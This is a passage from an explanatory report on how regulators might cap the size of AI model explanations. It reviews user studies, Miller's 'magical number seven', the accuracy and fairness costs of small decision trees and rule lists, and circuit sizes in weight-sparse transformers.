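A new concept cost readers as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. (Lage and colleagues write that length had a statistically significant effect only in the food version, but the p-values in their table are smaller for medicine.)

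Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept once and then used its name than when they spelled out the combination each time. One possible reason is that a name forces the reader to look in two places. The kind of question also mattered more than the length of the explanation. Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, much less than asking a "what if" question did. An overseer asks a "what if" question when checking whether an applicant of another nationality would have got the loan.

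None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead. In their pilot studies, time limits led to many more wrong answers. An auditor with a tight deadline should therefore expect a long explanation to cause mistakes, while one without a deadline may only take longer. The participants were also better than average at the task, since the researchers kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited online, mostly because the rest failed the practice questions.

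Longer explanations had benefits in some older experiments. Lage and colleagues cite work by Kulesza and others in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a recommendation system. They also cite a study of software that advises doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but made users rely on the software too much.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

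More recent work gives further reason to doubt that limits on explanations should be based on length. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) examined real conversations between people and AI systems and found no consistent link between how long a reply was and how difficult the conversation became. In conversations about finance, the link depended on style. When the AI's wording was hard to read, longer replies went with fewer predicted misunderstandings, perhaps because the extra words explained the difficult ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that cutting a technical explanation down to its technical terms could make it harder to understand.

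When people can choose how complex an explanation is, they seem to agree on what makes it simpler. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), 16 people adjusted the complexity of a language model's answers. When they lowered it, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted less text.

The kind of unit an explanation uses can matter more than the number of units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how much explanations help in predicting a language model's answers to altered questions. Naming the three most important features of the source text was no better than naming one. Pointing to whole sentences worked better than pointing to separate tokens (words or word fragments). The model's own written reasoning sometimes made predictions worse. For a question about who had supposedly killed a Mongol ruler, the prediction made without any explanation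 matched the model's answer, but it changed to "not available" when the reasoning was added.

Readers may also want more explanation than they can use. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who argued for a strict maximum of 32 concepts per explanation. Their participants most often preferred fewer than 16, but accuracy was highest with at most eight. An overseer who set the budget by readers' preferences might therefore set it too high. Readers' confidence is no better a guide. In an experiment for *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), different ways of simplifying an explanation affected people's speed and accuracy, though the effect on accuracy was only narrowly statistically significant, and had no detectable effect on how confident people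 felt.

Fidelity can also conflict with readability, as in the example of the supervisor. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that in some earlier data sets, people understood a model less well when its explanations were more correct, possibly because those explanations were also more complex. This literature is unlikely to produce one number for all purposes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey which found that the results of user studies often conflict, mainly because researchers evaluate explanations in different ways.

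### Where "about seven" comes from

Regulators who want a numerical limit may still find one in a BIS paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who write that people can understand only up to about seven rules or nodes. They attribute this limit to cognitive load theory, citing Candelon and colleagues (2023). INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article adapted from the Harvard Business Review, makes the same claim in very similar words and is probably a version of the work they cite. The article describes a comparison of the accuracy of simple and complex models on nearly 100 data sets, but no test of how many rules a reader can follow.

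Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use the number seven to argue that banks need tools that explain a model after the fact, and to warn that supervisors may fail to understand a model even when the bank has documented it. They don't propose seven as a ceiling, and both points are reasonable without the number.

The number seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven* (Miller, 1956), a review of experiments on perception and memory. In the memory experiments, people heard a list at one item per second and tried to repeat it. They managed about nine items when the list was zeros and ones, and about five when it was random short words. Miller noticed that people can also sort simple stimuli, such as tones of different pitch, into about seven categories. He argued that the two limits were different in kind, and suspected that the shared number was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

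Psychologists have since lowered the figure. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, puts the limit at about three or four items when people must attend to all of them at once. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites estimates that vary with the type of item, from about eight for digits to four or five for colors and one or two for shaded cubes. Miller told Cowan by email that he had rarely returned to the subject, except when people who apparently hadn't read his paper stretched its conclusions too far.

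The short-term memory limit applies poorly to an auditor's reading. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, short-term memory holds information for about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it. An auditor with a week and a notebook can reread one rule, write down what it does and move on to the next. Memory still limits how much the auditor can consider at one moment, so a single rule with nine conditions and two exceptions may be too much. This is a reason to limit the conditions in each rule, but it gives little guidance on how many rules to allow.

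The auditor's time is a better starting point for the total. Suppose an auditor checks every pair of rules for conflicts, or for groups that the two rules together exclude, at five minutes per pair. Ten rules make 45 pairs, which takes under four hours. A 40-hour week is enough for 31 rules. A hundred rules make 4,950 pairs and would take more than ten weeks. At one minute per pair, the weekly limit would be 69 rules. The five minutes is a guess, but an overseer can replace it with a measured figure by timing its own auditors, which isn't possible for the figure of seven.

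### Three rules can be harder than ten

The number of rules is a useful measure only if the rules are similarly difficult. Suppose that one bank submits ten plain rules, such as "refuse anyone who missed two payments in the last year". Another submits three rules, such as "refuse anyone whose adjusted stability index is below 0.4", that depend on five terms the bank has invented and defined in an appendix. At the rates that Lage and colleagues measured, having seven fewer lines saves the reader seven or eight seconds, but the five new concepts add about 30. This calculation is rough, since it combines separate experiments on artificial rules. It probably underestimates the time needed to read the three rules, because a stability index built from a dozen bank records is much harder to grasp than a concept from the experiments such as "rainy and grumpy".

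A bank could explain its network with the single rule "refuse anyone whose score is below 640". If the score is the network's own output, the rule has a fidelity of 100% but explains nothing. A circuit of five edges can also explain nothing if nobody knows what its nodes represent.

Counting concepts instead of rules would help, but what counts as one concept depends on the reader. Miller called the units of memory "chunks", groups of information that a person has learned to treat as one thing. A beginner at Morse code hears separate dots and dashes, while an experienced operator hears whole words. The psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to convert strings of zeros and ones into larger numbers as he heard them, and could eventually repeat about 40 digits, while untrained people managed nine. Similarly, "debt-to-income ratio" is one familiar idea to a loan officer but may be a calculation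 with several unfamiliar parts to an applicant. So a budget of "at most five new concepts" needs a list of the terms that the intended reader already knows.

### Choosing a unit

| Unit | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Anyone can count them | One rule may contain a single condition or twenty |
| Conditions per rule | Fits the limit on what people can hold in mind at once | Doesn't limit the total |
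| Distinct concepts | New concepts cost the most time in the experiments by Lage and colleagues | Somebody has to decide what the reader already knows |
| Words | Works for any text, and software can count them | Rewards dense, technical wording |
| Reading time | Measures what the reader is short of | Varies between readers, and checking takes longer than reading |
| Success at predicting the model | Tests whether the explanation works | Needs test readers, and may not show whether they can catch mistakes |

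The first four units are easy to apply. A developer can count rules or words before submitting anything, and disputes about the count are easy to settle. But all four are only proxies for what the overseer cares about. Reading time is a closer proxy, although it requires a standard reader. At 238 words a minute, the speed Suzuki and Wang used, a person could read about 570,000 words in a 40-hour week, but few people could check even a small fraction of that.

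How well readers can predict the model is arguably the best measure. It depends on both the explanation's fidelity and the reader's ability to use it, and a developer can't improve it just by replacing ten rules with three obscure ones. But in the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model were no better at catching its mistakes. An overseer could therefore test error detection directly, by giving readers explanations of different lengths for a model with known faults and counting how many faults they find.

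Such tests are too expensive to run on every submission, so it is probably more practical to use them to set limits on things that can be counted. For rule lists, these could be a maximum number of conditions per rule and of new concepts overall, with a looser limit on the number of rules. For prose, a word limit is simpler, but the results on jargon suggest that undefined terms need a limit too.

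### Which reader?

Customers rejected by a bank usually want to know why and what they could change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may suit these readers better than technical detail, and give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. One sentence may be enough for the customer, but not for an overseer looking for discrimination. In insurance, IAIS likewise expects auditors and supervisors to need fuller technical information than policyholders. Yet most of the existing requirements that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed don't distinguish between audiences.

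A caseworker, such as a loan officer who sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, is closest to the people in the apartment experiments. The officer has many cases and little time for each. The evidence supports a tight budget for this reader, along with two other measures. The software should point out what is unusual about a case. The officer should also write down a view before seeing the recommendation, a step that adds nothing to the explanation.

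These experiments are least informative about specialist auditors. Both of the large studies recruited people through an online marketplace for small tasks, paid them a few dollars at most or gave them an incentive to finish quickly, and tested them on subjects in which they had no special training. An auditor can learn a bank's vocabulary, run test cases and ask a colleague. A limit of eight items based on the lay experiments would almost certainly be too low for auditors, and could exclude the exceptions that a specialist would have found. A limit based on how many hours an explanation takes to check is easier to defend.

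### Auditors who use AI tools

The fourth reader is an auditor whose AI system can read documents and run tests. This auditor seems not to need a size limit. The system can go through a 5,000-page technical file, check each statement against the model's behavior, and flag what the bank put on page 900. A ceiling would only remove information the system could have used.

But the auditor then reads the AI system's report instead of the file. The report is itself a short explanation of a long one, so it has its own size and fidelity, and the system may leave out the newcomers just as the bank might have. An auditor who can't read the file can't tell whether this has happened. The problem gets worse if the same company built both the model and the AI reader, or if the two share a blind spot from training on similar data.

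How much the auditor has to trust the AI system depends on what it reports. If it finds an applicant whom the bank's rules would approve but the network refuses, the auditor can run that application and see the refusal, even if the system found the case by luck. For plain rule lists, ordinary software can also check all 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 rules for contradictions, without judging what the rules mean. But if the system reports that it found nothing wrong, the auditor has no single case to check and has to trust that the search was thorough.

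An overseer can measure the quality of that search by planting faults. If the overseer hides 20 rules in test models and the AI system finds 19, the observed detection rate is 95%, but with only 20 trials the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. The rate may also be lower for faults that a developer has deliberately hidden, since the overseer's may be easier to find.

AI readers therefore weaken the case for limiting the technical file, but not for limiting what a person must read before signing off. An overseer could require a complete file with no size limit for the AI tools and a short explanation for the person who makes the decision. The tools could then search for cases where the short explanation is wrong, and the auditor could confirm each one by running the model.

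## Limits on rules, features and tree size: what they cost

A model cap removes any worry about fidelity, but it may make the bank's decisions worse. How much worse depends on the bank's data, the kind of small model it uses and how hard it looks for a good one.

### Three kinds of small model

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits an applicant determines the decision. A lender's list might refuse anyone who missed two payments last year, approve anyone else whose income is at least three times the repayments, and refuse the rest. A decision tree takes each applicant through yes-or-no questions until they reach a leaf, which holds the decision. An overseer can limit the number of leaves or the depth, which is the most questions any applicant faces. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves.

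A point score gives each feature a whole number of points and approves applicants whose total reaches a threshold. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes a related kind of model, describes SLIM and RiskSLIM as ways to learn scores that people can add up by hand. A score with ten yes-or-no items covers all 1,024 kinds of applicant, while a tree that made the same decisions could need hundreds of leaves. A limit of ten lines is therefore much looser for a score than for a tree.

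Software usually builds a tree greedily: it picks the question that helps most at that step, splits the applicants, and repeats this in each branch without revising earlier choices. This works badly when two facts matter only in combination. Suppose applicants default if exactly one of two facts is true of them, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either fact alone leaves half of each branch defaulting, so neither question improves the predictions on its own, although a tree with four leaves that asks both would make no errors.

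Other software searches for the best tree outright. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the quantity to minimise as

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × (number of leaves of f),

where f is the tree, z₁ to zₙ are the past cases, and C is the price of a leaf. If C is 0.01, an extra leaf has to prevent more than one error per 100 cases to be worth having.

Nobody could check every possible tree one by one, but the penalty rules out most of them. Suppose the best tree so far has five leaves and gets 12% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.17. A tree with 17 leaves has a penalty of 0.17 even if it makes no errors, so the software can skip all trees of that size or larger. Applicants with identical files but different outcomes also help rule out trees, because every tree must get some of them wrong. Once no trees are left to check, the software has proved that its tree is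 the best. GOSDT, the program in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), produces such a proof. If the user stops it early, it reports how far its tree might be from the best.

When a bank complains to an overseer about a ten-leaf limit, the problem may be a poor ten-leaf tree rather than the limit. On a classic test problem, *Interpretable Machine Learning* shows a 16-leaf tree from CART, the standard greedy program, and a nine-leaf tree from GOSDT, which uses exact search. But exact search is slow. The survey's 2021 estimate was about ten minutes for thousands of cases with tens of yes-or-no features, so a lender with hundreds of features would have had to discard most of them first.

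### From two leaves to eight

Suppose 300 of 1,000 past loans ended in default. A decision tree with one leaf would approve every applicant and be wrong 300 times. The other figures here are invented, but they follow a common pattern.

| Leaves | Errors | Improvement | Error rate + 0.01 per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | – | 0.310 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 160 | 40 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 135 | 25 | 0.175 |
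| 5 | 120 | 15 | 0.170 |
| 6 | 112 | 8 | 0.172 |
| 7 | 107 | 5 | 0.177 |
| 8 | 104 | 3 | 0.184 |

Raising the cap from two leaves to eight removes 96 errors, 80 of them by the fifth leaf. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the software stops at five leaves, and with 0.02 it would stop at four.

The last few gains in accuracy may also not carry over to new cases, since a tree can fit chance patterns in past data that won't recur. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) compared GOSDT with a commercial program on FICO's credit data and on COMPAS, a data set about American defendants. The commercial program's larger trees did better on the data used to build them but no better on new cases. On data like these, a cap on leaves sacrifices little accuracy and may keep the bank from overfitting.

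But the eighth leaf could instead separate out newcomers to the country, whom the other seven misclassify. It corrects only three errors in 1,000, so the software drops it. The bank then gives newcomers the decision meant for longer-standing residents with similar files, though it isn't hiding anything.

A penalty and a hard cap can give different trees. In the example where default occurs when exactly one of two facts is true, the lowest error is 50% with one or two leaves, 25% with three, and zero with four. No value of C makes three leaves best, because any penalty low enough to justify three also justifies a fourth. A developer whose software accepts only a penalty would never find the tree that a three-leaf cap allows, and might report a loss of 50% instead of 25%.

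### Why the loss is often small

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining ones they can't. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. A few good counterexamples are enough to support the claim that they don't have to conflict, but an overseer also needs to know how often they do.

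Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, offer a reason to expect little conflict. They start from the observation that on a great many data sets, quite different methods perform about equally well. They study the "Rashomon set", named after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best. If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model. The kind of assumption that turns "probably" into a proof is easy to picture. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within some distance of it. If the set of good models is wide enough to contain a whole ball of that radius, the simple model closest to the ball's centre must be a good one. (A large set also leaves a developer free to choose the good model that looks most innocent.)

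The set of good models tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. Some borrowers default because of an illness or a divorce that no credit file could predict, and a complex model gains nothing useful by fitting those cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured the share of all possible models that were good, using decision trees and linear models on 19 data sets, and found that it fell as the models became more complex. A developer who suspects some noise can therefore expect simpler models to do well, even without knowing how much noise there is, but has to build one to confirm it.

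Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, studied two public-policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax inspectors could visit them. The researchers assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of the students and the inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses. So besides overall accuracy, they measured precision in the top 25%, which is the share of correct picks among the quarter of cases the model ranked highest.

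| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Crude baseline | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The best readable model was within about a percentage point of the best complex one in accuracy. However, the complex model's precision was seven points higher for the houses. If inspectors visited a quarter of the houses, using the readable model would lead to about 380 more wasted visits.

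These results are weaker evidence about caps than they seem, because the most accurate readable model had no size limit. It was a logistic regression, a weighted sum that can use all of the features. The decision tree is closer to what an overseer would get from a cap, and on the student data it lost seven points of accuracy and 19 of precision.

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models better, surveying 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Participants predicted the output of readable models no better than that of complex ones, and they found the readable models more confusing. Many who saw a tree diagram assumed that the question at the top was the most important feature, even when it wasn't. Participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, so auditors might do better, but a cap on a model's complexity doesn't guarantee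 that people will understand it.

### Where the loss is larger

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured what a retailer loses if its whole discount policy must fit into one sentence. The data came from an American retailer of electronics and other durable goods, which had mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers in 2003. Because the retailer chose the recipients at random, Zhang could estimate the profit from any other way of choosing them. The sentences joined clauses about past purchases with "and", "or" and "either but not both". The best three-clause sentence found picks customers who bought a lot at Christmas over the past two years but did not spend a lot in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

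| Policy | Profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Neural network | $3.03 |
| Three-clause sentence | $2.80 |
| Two-clause sentence | $2.76 |
| Coupons for everyone | $2.42 |

Replacing the network with the three-clause sentence lowers profit by 23 cents, or 7.5%. But the shop would have earned most of its profit by mailing everybody. Choosing customers with the network adds 61 cents, and the replacement loses about 38% of that gain. A developer will quote the 38% to oppose a cap and the 7.5% to support one.

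With more than three clauses, the difference from the network was no longer statistically significant, and profits dipped slightly after eight. Zhang attributes this to customers responding to the coupon in fairly similar ways, and expects complex models to have a larger advantage where responses vary more or the data set is larger. So the study does not show that a cap severely reduces profits, even in marketing, where firms personalise heavily.

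The sentence and the network agreed on about 76% of customers, while a policy of mailing nobody would have agreed with the network on about 82%. Only about a third of the customers the network selected were also selected by the sentence. The sentence would therefore be a terrible explanation of the network, but as a replacement it keeps more than 90% of the profit. This is an example of a large Rashomon set, in which many different models perform about equally well. Because of this, an overseer shouldn't use fidelity to judge a model that is going to replace another one.

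How the developer finds the small model also matters. When Zhang fitted a three-clause sentence to the network's choices instead of to the sales data, profit fell to $2.59. A complex model may still be a good source of candidate rules, even if it is a bad model to copy. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) took sets of 5 to 30 rules from a large collection of boosted trees. On four public data sets, these consistently beat small tree models built by other programs, including one that trained small trees to imitate the large model's predictions. The paper suggests that its rule sets won partly because they are more flexible than compact trees with the same number of rules, so a cap of ten rules reduces performance less if the overseer doesn't insist on a tree.

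The loss was larger on credit files. In the test by Blattner and colleagues, the lender's five-variable model explained only about half as much of the variation in repayment as the unconstrained trees, mostly because it left out so many variables. Firms may resist even small losses of accuracy. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable, however transparent a model was.

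However, a limit that hurts a firm doesn't always hurt the public. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang notes that competing firms may use complex models to offer customers better deals, whereas a monopolist may use the same models to extract as much money from them as possible. In a monopoly, part of the profit that a cap eliminates would have come at customers' expense.

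### Leaving the hard cases to a complex model

An overseer can also let the bank use a small tree for easy cases and a neural network for the rest. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, developed three ways to build such trees. The simplest grows an ordinary tree and then decides for each leaf whether to hand its cases over to the network. Suppose a leaf holds 100 past applicants, of whom the tree misjudges 20 and the network misjudges 8. If each handover counts as 0.05 of an error, the total for handing over the leaf is 8 + 5 = 13, which is less than 20, so the network gets these applicants. If each handover counts as 0.15 of an error, the total is 23, and the tree keeps them.

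On 15 real data sets, this simple method came within 0.6 percentage points of the more elaborate ones on average, including one that searches for the best tree. Schwartz and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the network is about equally accurate everywhere, it matters little which cases the tree passes to it. So with enough data, even a tree built without reference to the network has an error at most about 12.5 percentage points above that of the best tree that passes on the same share of cases.

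They also tried the method on bird photographs, using a tree of depth eight whose questions were about concepts that people understand. The combined system matched the accuracy of a model whose final stage was a network with about 60,000 parameters, and the tree decided 57% of the cases by itself. Images are much harder than loan records for small models, so the tree left the other 43% to the rest of the system. A tree of depth eight can have 256 leaves, so few people would read all of it, although each bird passes through at most eight questions.

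The tree appeals to an overseer because it also determines which cases go to the network. If the bank sends all newcomers to the network, a leaf of the tree shows it. The auditor still won't know how the network treats them, but will know which cases a targeted explanation should cover.

### Ten groups in ten leaves

Mathematicians have worked out how much a cap can worsen the results of clustering in the worst case. In clustering, software sorts cases into k groups without any right answers to learn from, as when an insurer divides its customers into ten types. A common method, k-medians, picks k centres and tries to minimise the total distance between customers and their nearest centres. The borders between the groups may depend on age, income and dozens of other features at once. To make the groups explainable, the insurer can define them by a tree with k leaves, one per group, whose questions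 each compare a single feature with a threshold.

Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, prove that for k groups, the best such tree has a clustering cost at most 1 + H(k−1) times that of the best unrestricted grouping, where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten groups, that is about 3.8 times. A simple algorithm achieves this bound on average. It starts from the unrestricted centres and makes random cuts, each separating at least two centres, until every centre has its own leaf.

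A small case shows where the sum comes from. Suppose a customer is at distance 1 from one centre and 100 from two others, each in a different direction. A random cut separates the customer from a centre with a probability proportional to its distance. The first cut therefore removes the near centre with probability 1/201. If it remains, the second cut removes it with probability 1/101. The customer ends up with a far centre about 1.5% of the time, which raises the expected distance from 1 to about 2.47. As the far centres move further away, the expected distance approaches 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5.

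The figure of 3.8 is exact for this algorithm, but the best tree for ten groups may do better. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for large k, there are data sets on which even the best tree has a total distance nearly ln k times the optimum. Since H(k−1) also grows like ln k, no other way of building the tree can do much better in the worst case when there are many groups. For k-means, which squares the distances, the worst-case ratio is much higher and grows at least in proportion to k.

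These are worst cases, and the paper notes that practical data often allow good trees. The worst cases also depend on allowing only one leaf per group. Each leaf covers a rectangle, so an L-shaped group needs two leaves to fit exactly. Extra leaves can't make the best tree worse, because the developer can leave them unused. With enough leaves, a tree can reproduce any grouping exactly. So an overseer who wants ten explainable groups should probably allow more than ten leaves.

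### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that, under certain assumptions, every simple rule for ranking applicants can be improved at once in efficiency (the average quality of the people it selects) and equity (the share of them from a disadvantaged group). This contradicts the common expectation that simple rules are fairer because anyone can inspect them. A rule is simple if it sorts applicants into cells, each of which fixes some features and ignores the rest, as a small tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score.

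In a hypothetical example, a bank has 100 applicants from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D. Applicants with identical files repay equally often in both groups, but fewer applicants in D have good files.

| File | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and clean record | 95% | 50 | 10 |
| Steady income only | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| Clean record only | 50% | 18 | 20 |
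| Neither | 20% | 12 | 50 |

The bank's simple rule uses only income. If the bank has money for 50 loans, it picks 50 people at random from the 100 with a steady income. On average, 81% of them repay and 30% come from D. If the bank instead lends first to the ten people in D who have both a steady income and a clean record, and picks the other 40 borrowers at random from the remaining 90, repayment rises to about 83% and D's share to 38%. The new rule does better on both measures for any number of loans below 100, and the two rules give identical results from 100 on. The general proof works similarly, by moving strong applicants from D up the ranking, or weak ones from A down, when a cell has grouped them with others.

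A second theorem concerns whether the bank gains from knowing an applicant's group. Among people with a steady income, 85% of those in A repay but only 72% of those in D, so a bank that sees only income can make money by penalising members of D. It would gain nothing from knowing the group if it saw both facts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. After the laws took effect, racial gaps in callbacks grew, possibly because employers used race to guess whether applicants had a record.

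Limits on the number of features can make this worse. In another of the paper's examples, an applicant is qualified if at least two of three facts are true. Suppose each fact is true of 90% of people in A and 10% of people in D, and the groups are equally large. If the bank may use only one variable and wants to accept half of the applicants, 91% of those it accepts will be qualified if it chooses by any one of the facts, and 97% if it chooses by group. The most accurate one-variable model therefore uses group membership, which has no effect on anybody's qualifications. An overseer who caps features should check which ones remain in the model, including stand-ins for group membership such as postcodes.

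The theorems do not show that removing a cap makes decisions fairer. With no limit, a bank that wants to be repaid would use both facts and lend first to the 60 people who have a steady income and a clean record. Repayment would be 95%, but only 17% of the borrowers would come from D, compared with 30% under the simple rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note the same effect in their own example, and it also appeared in the credit-file test by Blattner and colleagues, where the approval gap was widest with no limit. A profit-seeking bank has no reason to choose the fairer and more accurate rule, even though it exists.

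That rule also treats people with identical files differently according to their group, which lenders are often not allowed to do. The paper defends this on the grounds that the disadvantage could be something like coming from a poor region, which admissions officers, for instance, already take into account. In some cases the improved rule also has to choose at random between identical applicants.

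The theorems rest on fairly strong assumptions. Group D's share must shrink at every step up in quality, and a lower average isn't enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which A has the higher average, 0.18 against 0.17, but D has the higher average both among people with a certain feature and among people without it. A simple rule can be impossible to improve in that case. The theorems also leave out linear models, so they don't cover point scores. And they assume that the bank knows the true quality of every kind of applicant. A real bank with only ten people in D who have good files could easily mistake a repayment rate of 80% for one of 95%.

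Finally, both the improvement and the extra complexity can be small. In the loan example, the better rule takes three lines, one more than the original: people in D with a steady income and a clean record first, then everyone else with a steady income, then the rest. An overseer can look for such cases by asking the developer for the best model with one or two rules more than the cap, and comparing how each version treats the groups that might lose out.

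## Limits on circuit size inside neural networks

Rule lists and small decision trees can work well on loan files, but models this simple cannot write computer code. A strict cap on model complexity would effectively ban language models, so an overseer who wants something short to read has to limit the size of the explanation instead. The most detailed explanations available are circuits, the nodes and edges in a network that carry out a single task.

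### What an overseer would count

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, units called neurons compute numbers called activations, and the model's weights determine how strongly each activation affects later ones. Other units, called attention heads, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the finest level of detail, each node of a circuit is one activation and each edge is one weight.

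Many researchers draw circuits more coarsely. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, usually treats a whole attention head, or all the neurons in a layer, as one node. An edge between two such nodes can stand for thousands of weights, so a limit of fifty edges is very strict for fine-grained circuits but quite loose for these coarser ones.

An overseer could also cap the number of features active at once. A feature is a property of the text that the network represents, such as "past tense". A single neuron in an ordinary network usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers often use a separate tool to rewrite activations as features. A cap might allow 50 active features per token out of thousands.

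To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with uninformative values such as zeros, each node's average, or values from a different input, and see whether the network can still do the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that small, reasonable-looking changes to this procedure often change the circuit's score significantly. A size limit therefore means little unless the overseer also specifies the ablation method and the score a circuit must reach.

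### Training a network to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary networks tend to be large. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to shrink them by changing how the network learns. They trained small language models on Python code, set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero. When each neuron has few connections, the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

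This is a kind of model cap meant to make short explanations possible, although the resulting models are still far too big to read in full.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a pruning program gave every node an on-off switch and searched for the smallest circuit, or group of nodes, that could do the task with a loss of 0.15. It held the switched-off nodes at their average activation. At that loss, the circuit gives the right token a geometric-mean probability of about 86%, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86.

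The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model, which lacks the limit on weights. The two models had the same pretraining loss, so they were about equally good at predicting code. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

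The 16-fold difference means that an explanation's loss curve depends on how the developer trained the model. One developer might need 800 edges to meet a limit that another meets with 50, even if their models are equally capable. Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

### Nine edges for a quotation mark

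The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to trace by hand. An early layer computes two numbers at each token. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, so it shows where the string began. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. There, a positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

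This explanation is unusually complete, but it covers only what these parts do when the model closes a string. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of those edges. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training data, and an overseer could not learn about those other uses from the diagram.

### A circuit that predicted a failure

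In a second task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold.

The model can miscount brackets because it relies on an average, which falls as a list gets longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model should wrongly close only one. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, closing two brackets when only one is needed. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of input,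 and both caused the expected mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

The researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes they had not seen, and the full, unpruned model then made those mistakes. These correct predictions are better evidence for the explanation than its small size or low loss.

The size of this circuit is harder to determine. The simplified diagram has seven nodes and four edges, but the main channels have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and parts the description leaves out account for another 1,217. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, a step they warn can hide what a network is doing. A developer required to report the circuit's size could therefore justify several very different numbers.

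Gao and colleagues examined three circuits in this way, spending about a day on each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple. They could only partly understand the third, which tracks a variable's type.

### What sparse training costs

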